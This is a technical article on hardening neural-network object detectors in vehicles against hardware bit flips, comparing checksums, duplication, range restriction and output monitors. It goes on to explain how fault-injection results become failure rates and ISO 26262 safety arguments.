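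One checksum study, *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2024), protected a detector, YOLOv3 with 8-bit weights. A small extra network predicts which images and layers are sensitive to faults, and the program applies strict checks only to those. Checking everything added 1.62 milliseconds to an inference of 11.65 milliseconds, or 14%. The selective version added 0.88 milliseconds, or 7.5%, including the time for the prediction, and kept nearly the same accuracy. The study reports only accuracy, not whether the remaining errors were ghosts or missed objects.

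### Running twice and comparing

Duplication means running the detector twice on the same image and comparing the results. If they differ, the system can run the detector again or slow the vehicle down. With three runs, a majority vote can also pick the correct result. Duplication can catch any transient error that reaches the output, whatever the corrupted value is. However, in their 2018 study of the pedestrian detector HOG and the first YOLO, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues reported that full duplication adds about 150% to execution time.

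Both runs can also produce the same error. A multiplier with a stuck bit may corrupt the same calculation twice, and a corrupted weight affects both runs if they read it from the same memory. A second chip with its own copy of the weights avoids both problems.

Comparing two lists of boxes can be as easy as comparing two labels. If both runs use identical software and hardware and round the same way, the program can compare the outputs bit by bit. It will also raise an alarm for harmless differences, such as a confidence that changes from 0.92 to 0.90.

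Comparing the two copies' outputs is harder if the copies run on different chips or use different GPU libraries. Rounding might give a pedestrian a confidence of 0.5001 in one copy and 0.4999 in the other, so that with a threshold of 0.5 only one copy reports the pedestrian. A classifier has this problem only when its two best classes are almost tied, but a detector compares thousands of candidates with a threshold, and any of them could be close to it. The program therefore has to match boxes by class and overlap, and tolerate small differences in confidence. It could raise an alarm only if a box above 0.6 in one list has no matching box above 0.4 in the other.

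Voting also has to work object by object. If two of three copies detect a pedestrian and the third detects a ghost car instead, the vote should keep the pedestrian and drop the car. The program must then choose coordinates for the pedestrian, for example by averaging the two matching boxes.

### Duplicating only some layers

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues reduced the overhead by duplicating only the most vulnerable layers. They define a layer vulnerability factor (LVF) as the number of silent corruptions divided by the number of faults injected into that layer. In YOLO, the factor fell in the layer just before each max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest of four values, discarding any errors in the other three.

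The LVF alone doesn't show which layers are worth duplicating, because a slow layer collects more faults and a layer with many instructions costs more to repeat. The researchers therefore rank layers by

number of instructions / (execution time × LVF).

A high value means that duplicating a layer adds a lot of computation for little benefit. For example, two layers might both execute 2 billion instructions in 1 millisecond, with LVFs of 0.2 and 0.05. Their values would be 10 and 40, so an engineer short of computing time would stop duplicating the second layer before the first.

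For faults in instruction results, leaving 10% of YOLO's errors undetected lowered the overhead to 57%, and leaving 20% undetected lowered it to 45%. The team appears to have calculated these figures from the first campaign, without injecting faults into a partly duplicated YOLO. They did test a hardened HOG, which detected more than 80% of the errors with a major impact on the detections, at an overhead of 11.8% on a chip with error-correcting memory. Without it, the program also had to duplicate and check stored values, and the overhead rose to 84.8%.

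An engineer should measure the factors with the kind of fault the duplication is meant to catch, because Passarello's error patterns and random bit flips pointed to different layers of YOLOv3.

### Keeping values within bounds

Range restriction limits or removes values outside the range seen in fault-free runs. To find that range, an engineer runs the network without faults on sample images and records the lowest and highest values at each protected layer. Syed and colleagues used 20% of the training images for this step. In operation, an extra step compares each value with its layer's recorded limits before passing it on.

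*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) introduces Ranger, which clamps a value outside the bounds to the nearest bound. Clipper, also from 2020, sets the value to zero instead.

Suppose a layer's bounds are 0 and 20, and one of its activations feeds an objectness score with a weight of 0.3. The table shows the effect of a bit flip in this activation on a patch of road with a raw score of −4 and a pedestrian with a raw score of 3. The numbers are invented, and the confidences are calculated from the raw scores with YOLOv3's logistic function.

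| | Patch of road | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activation | 0.75 | 18 |
| Activation after the flip | 2.6 × 10^38 (bit 30) | 3.3 × 10^20 (bit 29) |
| Confidence without a fault | 0.018 | 0.95 |
| Confidence with the fault, no protection | 1 | 1 |
| Confidence with Ranger | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Confidence with Clipper | 0.014 | 0.083 |

On the road, where the correct value is 0.75, Ranger's 20 is still enough to create a ghost, while Clipper's zero is almost right. For the pedestrian, Ranger's 20 is close to the correct 18, but Clipper's zero makes the detector miss her. Small activations are far more common than large ones, so zero is usually the better guess. This fits Syed and colleagues' finding that Clipper protected YOLOv3 and SSD better than Ranger did.

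Chen and colleagues tested Ranger on eight networks. Ranger lowered the rate of silent corruption from 14.92% to 0.44% in the classifiers and from 23.76% to 2.49% in two driving networks. It added 0.53% to the computation on average. Geissler and colleagues, who worked with classifiers, also used the bounds to detect faults, so that an out-of-range value can trigger a second run instead of a repair.

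Protection left a larger share of errors in the driving networks than in the classifiers. Ma and Bloom argue that clipping suits classifiers better than networks that predict quantities, because a quantity depends on the size of the internal values as well as their pattern. A detector does both, classifying boxes and predicting their coordinates. If the bounds for YOLOv3's raw width output are −2 and 2, Ranger turns a huge value into 2, which still makes the box 7.4 times as wide as its anchor. Clipper replaces the huge value with zero, which makes the box as wide as its anchor, a width that is at least plausible.

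### Bounds inside attention blocks

Ranger and Clipper normally check values only after activation functions such as ReLU. This works well in a convolutional network because an activation function follows nearly every layer, and a single wrong activation affects only its neighbourhood before the next check. An attention block has several linear layers without a ReLU between them, so a huge value in one layer can spread to many queries before it reaches a check. The block's softmax is not a good place to add a check because restricting it would impair the block's function and accuracy, as Syed and colleagues explain.

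Their Global Clipper therefore also checks the linear layers inside the attention blocks. For a value x and the bounds of its layer, the output is

- 0, if x is below the lower bound or above the upper bound,
- 0, if x is infinity or NaN,
- x otherwise.

One experiment flipped a high bit in a linear layer of DINO-DETR and recorded the mean and variance of that layer's values. Ranger and Clipper, placed only at the activation functions, could not restore the mean and variance, but Global Clipper brought them close to their fault-free levels.

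In the full campaign on DINO-DETR, Global Clipper cut faulty detections to nearly 0% for neuron faults and to less than about 3% for weight faults. On KITTI, it also restored the AP50 that weight faults had lowered. The paper's abstract mentions only the reduction to 0% and omits the higher figure for weight faults. Weight faults are probably harder to repair because a wrong weight in a linear layer affects the same output value at every position. Global Clipper can remove the huge numbers, but it then sets that value to zero across the whole image.

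Global Clipper worked less well than expected on Lite-DETR. Syed and colleagues combined the two repairs in a Global Hybrid Clipper, which sets values to zero after activation functions and clamps them in the linear layers. For neuron faults, this lowered faulty detections from 4.5% to 0.5%. They don't explain why clamping helped in the linear layers, but perhaps those layers normally produce large positive and negative values, for which zero is a poor substitute.

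The remaining 0.5% is for faults in the sign and exponent bits, and corresponds to about 0.14% when rescaled to all 32 bits. All the faults were in the linear layers that the new bounds protect, so the results don't show how well the method handles faults in the rest of the model.

The full method checks all four linear layers in an attention block. When the team injected faults into the first of these layers, checking only the value and output projections worked about as well. The team describes the overhead as minimal but gives no running times.

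### Errors that stay within the bounds

Range restriction catches values that are too large, but many real corrupted values aren't. In the gate-level study by Tung and colleagues, about half of the corrupted values were zeros, most of the rest were ordinary numbers with flipped bits, and only 1% were infinity or NaN. A zero lies within the bounds of almost any layer. Even a flip in the highest exponent bit can go undetected, because it turns the pedestrian's activation of 18 into practically 0. The detector then misses the pedestrian, as it does after Clipper's repair in the table, and no check raises an alarm.

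Some evidence from detectors supports the usual argument that errors within the normal range are often harmless. In Passarello's tests on YOLOv3, only 1.5% of wrong values within the normal range were critical, compared with 47.9% of those outside it. But 9.3% of zeros were critical, which is too many to ignore if half of all corrupted values are zeros.

A rough calculation from the two studies suggests that about 6.4% of single errors in YOLOv3 would be critical if the errors had the gate-level mix of values and all the numbers with flipped bits stayed within the bounds. Replacing every infinity and NaN with zero would lower this only to about 5.5%. These percentages are only illustrative, because the mix describes permanent faults and real faults often corrupt many values at once. The fault-injection tests of Ranger and Global Clipper don't resolve this uncertainty, because they did not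 inject large blocks of zeros into detectors.

Range restriction therefore protects well against bit flips in unprotected memory that holds floating-point numbers, but much less well against faults in the arithmetic, where checksums or duplication work better. It also helps less in a detector with 8-bit activations, because the 8-bit format already limits every value to roughly the range the engineer chose when converting the network.

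### Training the network with faults

In fault-aware training, engineers corrupt the network while it learns, so that it relies less on any single number. The trained network takes no longer to run. Cano-Páez and colleagues list three drawbacks: training takes more energy, accuracy without faults may fall, and engineers can't apply the method to a network that has already been trained and validated. For a vehicle, engineers would therefore have to validate the detector again.

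Ma and Bloom combine such training with a repair during operation. They train the network so that about 95% of the signal in each layer fits a small set of smooth wave patterns. A corrupted number stands out, and the program replaces it with an estimate from the numbers around it. This can catch some errors that lie within the normal range. The method extended the time before the network needed fresh weights by a factor of about 2 at both error limits, compared with 1.62 and 1.07 for SECDED. They tested it on six tasks with small, fully connected networks. The method is interesting for box coordinates because it focuses on predicted quantities, but it still needs to be tested on convolutions and on a detector.

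They also avoided the common mistake of testing a network on the same kinds of faults used to train it. During training they set blocks of weights to zero or reversed their signs, but in the evaluation they flipped bits, so a network that had learned to tolerate only the artificial training faults would have done badly.

### Checking the finished boxes

A program can also check for implausible output without using any information about the network. The simplest check is a limit on the number of boxes. COCO's training images have at most 63 labelled objects, so a limit of 100 confident boxes would catch a typical corrupted YOLOv3 image from that dataset, which has 333 ghosts. On KITTI the same fault added only 36 ghosts on average, too few to exceed that limit. But those ghosts covered 63% of the picture, so a limit on the occupied area would catch many of those images. Neither limit would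 help with Faster R-CNN, whose corrupted output has missing objects but no extra ones.

Comparing frames can reveal missing objects as well. Draghetti, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Errors in Convolutional Neural Networks Using Inter Frame Spatio-Temporal Correlation*, assume that two nearly identical images should produce similar predictions. If the pixels hardly change but the predictions do, the program flags a possible error. Deciding when two images are similar enough is difficult, because a change in brightness or a movement of the camera can cause a false alarm, and the threshold needs tuning for each environment. The method can also detect a permanent fault only in the frame where it begins, because the corrupted predictions after that are similar to each other.

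*Failing to Learn*, a study of perception in self-driving cars, uses a similar idea to find objects that a detector misses on healthy hardware. It compares consecutive frames, as well as the left and right images of a stereo camera. The stereo comparison could in principle expose a transient fault in one of the two inferences, but a corrupted weight would affect both.

Two monitors from 2026 use neural networks. In one, Cano-Páez and colleagues train a small network to judge whether a classifier's scores form a plausible pattern. In one example, a flipped bit made a classifier read a handwritten 5 as a 7. For a real 7, the score for "6" is normally the lowest, but here it was among the highest. The monitor recognised single errors with over 90% accuracy. The team tested it only on classifiers, and a detector would need a version that can judge thousands of candidates, most of them background.

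*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tests a monitor on the detector YOLOv8, but for ordinary mistakes rather than hardware faults. The monitor compares YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a large general-purpose image network, and rejects images in which YOLOv8 has probably missed a person. YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the accepted images, compared with 64.3% in all images. A corrupted feature map might also disagree with DINO's features, but nobody has shown this yet. The monitor must run a second large network, and its threshold allows false alarms on 5% of safe images. At 30 frames a second, that could mean more than one false alarm per second.

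### Testing the protected detector

A test should run the protected and unprotected detectors on the same images with the same faults, and count ghost objects and missed objects separately. If a protection removes hundreds of ghosts but makes the detector miss a pedestrian, average precision could hide that miss. The faults should include some that the protection is unlikely to catch.

| Protection | Faults it should stop | Faults that test its limits |
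|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | one flipped bit per word | several flips in one word; errors in the arithmetic |
| Checksums | large errors in a matrix product | several errors in one row; small errors; weights corrupted before the checksum |
| Duplication | transient errors in one run | stuck bits; corrupted weights that both runs share |
| Range restriction | flips that produce huge values | zeros; values within the bounds; outdated values |
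| Fault-aware training | faults like those in training | other kinds of fault |
| Output checks | floods of ghosts; sudden jumps | one or two missed objects; permanent faults |

The campaign should also inject faults into the protection's own bounds, checksums and comparison code, because a flipped bit in a stored bound could make Clipper erase a whole layer's output for every image.

The test also needs many fault-free images that the engineers did not use to set the bounds or thresholds. Night scenes or glare may produce activations that never occurred in the images they did use, and Clipper would set these correct values to zero. At 30 frames a second, a check that wrongly reacts to one frame in 1,000 raises a false alarm about every 33 seconds. If each alarm triggers a second inference, the computer must have time to finish it before the next frame arrives, so the engineers have to measure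 the running time on the vehicle's own hardware.

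## Turning injection counts into failure rates and a safety argument

An injection campaign measures the share of injected faults that change the detections, but a car maker has to show how often dangerous failures happen per hour of driving. To estimate that rate, an analyst multiplies the measured share by the rate at which faults occur. Engineers give the result in FIT ("failures in time"), where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. Syed and colleagues mention that their corruption rates could be used for such an estimate, but they don't calculate it. Both the measured share and the fault rate need some checking before an analyst multiplies them.

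### How precise a measured rate is

If n independent injections change the detections in a share p of cases, the 95% interval extends on either side of p by about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

For a rate of 1.5% from 50,000 injections, this margin is 0.11 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 1.39% and 1.61%. For 4.2%, the margin is 0.18 points.

The campaigns by Qutub and colleagues and by Syed and colleagues each used 1,000 images about 50 times over, so their injections were not fully independent. If some images are much more sensitive than others, 50 injections into one image give less information than 50 injections into different images. Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the margin of error by √(1 + (m − 1) × ρ), where m is the number of injections per image and ρ is the correlation between outcomes on the same image. The table applies this correction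 to four invented cases with an average rate of 1.5%.

| How the failures are spread over the images | ρ | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All images fail equally often | 0 | 0.11 |
| Half fail 1% of the time, half 2% | 0.002 | 0.11 |
| One in ten fails 15% of the time, the rest never | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 1.5% of the images always fail, the rest never | 1 | 0.75 |

Moderate differences between images hardly matter, and the first two rows are probably closer to the truth for weight faults, since the position of the flipped bit largely determines the outcome. An analyst with the saved results can compute the interval without guessing ρ. This involves drawing 1,000 images at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recomputing the rate from all their injections. The spread of the rates over a few thousand repetitions gives the interval.

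Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues (2018) state that 5,000 injections keep the margin of error to at most 1.96 points. This bound is cautious, since the formula gives 1.39 points at a share of 50%, where the margin is widest. At a share of 1.5% it gives 0.34 points, so the analyst should ask for the interval around the actual result.

For permanent faults, the sample size is the number of faults, not the number of images. Qutub and colleagues tested 1,000 stuck weight bits on 126 frames each, so their sample size is 1,000 across 126,000 inferences. They tested only the eight exponent bits, so their 3% rate for persistent ghosts, which is rescaled to all 32 bits, corresponds to about 12% of the faults they injected. The interval for the rescaled rate is roughly 2.5% to 3.5%. Spreading the same 1,000 faults over all 32 bits would have widened it to 1.9% to 4.1%, so concentrating on the harmful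 bits gives a more precise estimate as long as someone rescales the result.

### Correcting for the tested bits

If a campaign flips only k of the 32 bits, the rate for a random flip in the whole number is

p = (k / 32) × p_tested + (1 − k / 32) × p_untested.

Syed and colleagues measured 4.5% for Lite-DETR over nine bits outside the mantissa, and the earlier comparison of detectors rescaled this to 1.3% by treating mantissa flips as harmless. If one mantissa flip in 1,000 changed the detections, the result would rise by only 0.07 points. Testing 3,000 mantissa flips would be enough to check this, because if none changed the detections, the mantissa rate would be below 0.1% with 95% confidence.

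Under neuron faults, Lite-DETR's rescaled rate is lower than that of the worst detector tested by Qutub and colleagues. Without the correction, Lite-DETR would look two and a half times as fragile as that detector.

The number format also changes the percentage. In BF16, nine of the 16 bits are sign or exponent bits, so Lite-DETR's 4.5% would become 2.5% per random flip, twice the FP32 figure. But a BF16 model has half as many bits for a neutron to hit, so failures per hour would stay the same. An engineer who compared only the percentages would wrongly reject BF16.

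The formula assumes that every bit is equally likely to flip, which is reasonable for memory cells. For other faults, each bit needs its own weight,

p = w_0 × p_0 + w_1 × p_1 + … + w_31 × p_31,

where w_b is the probability that the fault hits bit b and p_b the share of flips there that change the detections. In the arithmetic of a GPU, Tung and colleagues found the lowest flip rates in the exponent, so equal weights would exaggerate the danger. They also found that most corrupted numbers had several flipped bits, and no weighting of single-flip results can reproduce those.

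Campaigns also differ in the number of faults per inference. Syed and colleagues ran some experiments with ten flips at once. If one flip corrupts 1.3% of inferences and the flips act independently, ten flips would corrupt about 12%.

### From a percentage to failures per hour

The following estimate covers bit flips in YOLOv3's stored weights, without memory protection. It assumes about 62 million weights and a raw upset rate of 100 FIT per megabit. The upset rate is a round placeholder, not a measurement.

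1. At 32 bits each, the weights occupy 1,984 megabits.
2. At 100 FIT per megabit, they suffer 198,400 flips per billion hours, or one about every 5,000 hours.
3. If 1.5% to 4.2% of the flips corrupt the detections, the failure rate is about 3,000 to 8,300 FIT.

The range in the third step covers all three detectors that Qutub and colleagues tested. YOLOv3's rate on KITTI was 3.2%, which gives 6,300 FIT, or one corrupting fault every 158,000 hours. Few cars run that long, but a fleet of a million cars that each drive for an hour a day would have about six such faults a day.

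The raw upset rate is the least reliable number here, and it should come from the memory's maker or from a beam test of the same part. Published figures for whole chips vary widely. Saxena's NVIDIA slides give tens of thousands of transient faults per billion hours before protection, which suggests the placeholder may be too high. Syed and colleagues cite an estimate that a 100-core system may fail every 1.5 hours, which would be about 670 million FIT. YOLOv3's calculated failure rate is proportional to the raw upset rate, so at 1 FIT per megabit it would be 63 FIT.

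A complete estimate adds up similar products for every part of the chip. Feature maps take up memory only while the detector needs them. If they occupied 100 megabits at a time and 1% of flips there corrupted the output, they would add 100 FIT at the same raw rate. Neuron faults are about half as likely as weight faults to corrupt an image, but in this example they contribute only a sixtieth as much to the total because feature maps occupy fewer bits. For the arithmetic and control circuits, the estimate requires a fault rate from the chip maker and the share of faults that corrupt the output, measured in an injection campaign with realistic faults.

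Error-correcting memory corrects single-bit flips, which removes nearly all of the 6,300 FIT. The remaining failure rate from faults in the weights depends on how often one particle flips several bits of the same word. Neither the placeholder nor the single-flip percentages apply to those events.

### Faults that outlast one image

In the experiments that produced the 1.5% to 4.2% range, Qutub and colleagues restored the weight after each image. In a car, a flipped weight stays wrong until the computer reloads it, and at 30 frames per second it is used in 108,000 inferences per hour. The failure rate should therefore use the probability that the fault corrupts at least one of those inferences, which can be much higher than the probability for a single inference.

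How much higher depends on how often each fault changes the output. If 3% of faults corrupt every image and the rest never corrupt any, the share of harmful faults is 3% over one image or a whole day. Suppose instead that another 20% of faults each change one image in 1,000, perhaps by hiding a pedestrian detected with confidence barely above the threshold. A campaign with one image per fault would measure 3.02%, so it would barely register this second group. After a minute of driving, 83% of the faults in that group would have changed at least one image, and the share of harmful faults would be about 20%. The estimate for YOLOv3 would rise from 6,000 to 39,000 FIT.

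Most of those additional failures would be single-frame errors, which a tracker can tolerate. For a vehicle, the share of faults that cause a persistent error, measured on video, is more useful. Qutub and colleagues found a 3% share for persistent ghosts using bits stuck at 1, but it should also apply to flipped weights. The highest exponent bit of a weight is almost always 0, so a flip sets it to 1 until the weights are reloaded. The 3% share gives about 6,000 FIT for persistent ghosts alone.

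A rate in FIT measures how often failures begin, but not how long they last. If the computer reloads its weights every hour, a harmful bit flip lasts half an hour on average, or 54,000 frames. Reloading them every 0.3 seconds would limit it to nine frames, too few to meet the test of ten frames out of 15. The computer would have to copy 248 megabytes from a protected source each time, or about 830 megabytes a second.

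### The target for the highest integrity level

Manufacturers who follow ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions, define safety goals such as "the car must not brake hard without a reason". They assign each goal an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding. Part 5 of the standard covers hardware, including the evaluation of its random failures. According to ISO, Part 5 does not address how well a system performs when it works as intended.

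Infineon's *AURIX™ MCU*, a chip maker's summary of the 2018 edition, lists the targets for ASIL D. Random hardware failures should violate the safety goal fewer than 10^(−8) times per hour (10 FIT). The single-point fault metric should be at least 99%. The latent-fault metric, which concerns faults that stay hidden until a second one occurs, should be at least 90%.

The 6,300 FIT in the example is about 600 times the first target of 10 FIT. The gap is wider in practice because the target covers all the hardware that can violate the safety goal, so only part of the 10 FIT can be allocated to the weight memory. Part 5 does let manufacturers allocate 10 FIT to each system if several systems, up to ten, work together on the same goal.

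Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues summarise ASIL D as requiring 10 FIT and the ability of every component to detect 99% of its faults. This detection requirement is stricter than the standard, whose single-point fault metric counts harmless faults as well as detected ones. The metric is the share of the hardware's failure rate that cannot violate the safety goal on its own. If only 3.2% of the flips in YOLOv3's weights matter, the weight memory reaches 96.8% with no protection. Suppose a range restriction lowered the 3.2% to 0.14%, the rescaled rate that remained for neuron faults in the protected Lite-DETR. The metric would rise to 99.86% and pass, but the memory would still contribute about 280 FIT. A supplier that meets "the 99% target" may therefore still have a detector far above 10 FIT.

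A campaign also has to be large enough to demonstrate such a low rate. If 50,000 random weight flips in a protected detector cause no failure, the true share of flips that cause one could still be as high as 0.006% at 95% confidence. Multiplying that share by 198,400 FIT gives 12 FIT, just above the target. Showing a rate below 10 FIT would take about 60,000 injections without a failure, and showing a rate below 1 FIT would take about 600,000.

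Engineers express the target as an average probability of failure per hour over the vehicle's operating life. According to *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF) in the New Version* (2018), reliability engineers had not commonly used this measure. The average matters for protections that can break unnoticed. Suppose the error-correction circuit fails silently at a rate of 10 FIT and the car has an operating life of 10,000 hours. By the end of that life, the circuit has a one in 10,000 chance of no longer working. The 6,300 FIT of uncorrected flips then contribute 0.6 FIT at the end of the car's life and an average of 0.3 FIT over the whole of it.

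The standard notes that its target values "do not have an absolute significance" and serve mainly to compare a new design with existing ones. A manufacturer may derive a different target from field data on a similar, trusted design, or miss the target and give a justification, which an assessor then has to judge. The standard is stricter about the fault rates used as inputs, which have to come from a recognised industry source, from field statistics with a confidence of at least 70%, or from expert judgement under criteria set beforehand. The 100 FIT per megabit used above would therefore not qualify.

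### Three standards for one missed pedestrian

The same missed pedestrian can fall under different standards, depending on why the detector missed her.

| Standard | Cause it deals with | Example | What the manufacturer has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | malfunctions | a flipped weight erases the pedestrian's box | hardware failures rarely enough violate each safety goal |
| ISO 21448 | a design that falls short although everything works | the healthy detector misses her in fog | the remaining risk from such shortcomings is acceptable |
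| ISO/PAS 8800 | both, in the parts of the vehicle that use AI | either of the above | an argument, specific to the project, that the AI parts are safe enough |

The third document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts and extends the other two standards for AI. According to its introduction, AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements to guarantee acceptable risk. It therefore provides principles for building the safety argument. A separate vehicle-level analysis has to identify the hazards. The scope explicitly includes random hardware errors, so injection results belong in this argument. The document also applies to AI used as a safety mechanism, so a neural network that monitors the detector needs its own safety argument.

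Low ordinary error rates and low fault rates need separate evidence, even though ordinary mistakes are far more common. A fault-free detector that misses a visible pedestrian in one frame out of 1,000 does so 108 times per hour of footage with a pedestrian in view, while a corrupting weight fault occurs once every 158,000 hours. But developers see ordinary misses in testing and design the tracker and the other sensors to cope with them. A corrupted weight can fill the picture with false detections for half an hour, which no test on fault-free hardware would have shown.

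### Why boxes complicate the argument

For a classifier, an engineer can often decide in advance which errors are dangerous. A classifier for 50 traffic signs can confuse them in 2,450 ways, counting each direction separately. The engineer can go through these once and mark those that violate a safety goal, such as reading "stop" as a speed limit. The rate at which faults cause the marked confusions can then go directly into the FIT calculation.

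No such list exists for a detector, because the same change to the boxes can be harmless in one scene and fatal in another. In the earlier example, a car at 50 km/h could still stop in time if the detector missed a pedestrian 30 metres ahead for 29 frames, but only seven frames if the pedestrian was 20 metres ahead. The count of changed images doesn't include distances or speeds, so it can't show how much of the 6,300 FIT comes from faults that violate a safety goal.

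The targets also apply to each safety goal separately. Ghost detections count against the goal of avoiding needless braking, and missed detections count against the goal of braking for people. For Faster R-CNN, nearly all the failures would count against the second goal. YOLOv3's corrupted images tend to contain both kinds of error, so one fault may count in full against both goals. The analyst therefore can't simply divide the 6,300 FIT between them.

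Engineers can treat every changed list of boxes as a violation. This overstates the danger but avoids any argument about scenes, and a detector with strong protection may still meet the target. Alternatively, they can weight the failures by situation. If a persistent ghost is dangerous only when another car follows closely, which happens 10% of the time, 6,000 FIT become 600. However, engineers already consider how often the vehicle is in the dangerous situation when they assign an ASIL, so discounting the failure rate for the same reason would count that frequency twice.

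### Checklist for a resilience report

These questions apply to a published paper as well as to a supplier's report.

1. **Which system?** The report should name the detector, its version, the number format, the confidence and overlap thresholds, and the hardware and software that will run in the vehicle.
2. **Where did the faults go?** Look for layers that the campaign left out, and check whether it chose layers by size or with equal probability.
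3. **Which bits, and how many at once?** If the campaign flipped only some bits, rescale the rate before comparing it with any other.
4. **How long did each fault last?** A rate for weights restored after every image is too low for a system that reloads them once per trip.
5. **How many different faults and images?** The interval should allow for reused images, and a result of zero failures needs an upper limit.
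6. **What counted as a failure?** Ghosts and misses should have separate counts, and the report should explain how it treats NaN and infinity.
7. **A percentage of what?** A share of all injected faults can enter the FIT formula directly. A share of silent corruptions first needs the rate of those corruptions.
8. **Did anyone test video?** Without it, nobody knows which errors last long enough to get past a tracker.
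9. **Where does the raw fault rate come from?** It should apply to the memory and logic in the product, and include events that flip several bits.
10. **What does the total include?** Weights, feature maps, arithmetic, control logic and the protection's own circuits each need an entry, even if it is zero.
11. **Did the test include faults that the protection cannot catch?** If not, the residual rate is a best case.
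12. **Which safety goal does each failure count against?** The report should also state how much of that goal's target the detector may use.
13. **Can someone else repeat it?** PyTorchALFI, the tool by Gräfe and colleagues, saves the faults and settings automatically, so a supplier who used it, or a similar tool, has little reason to withhold them.
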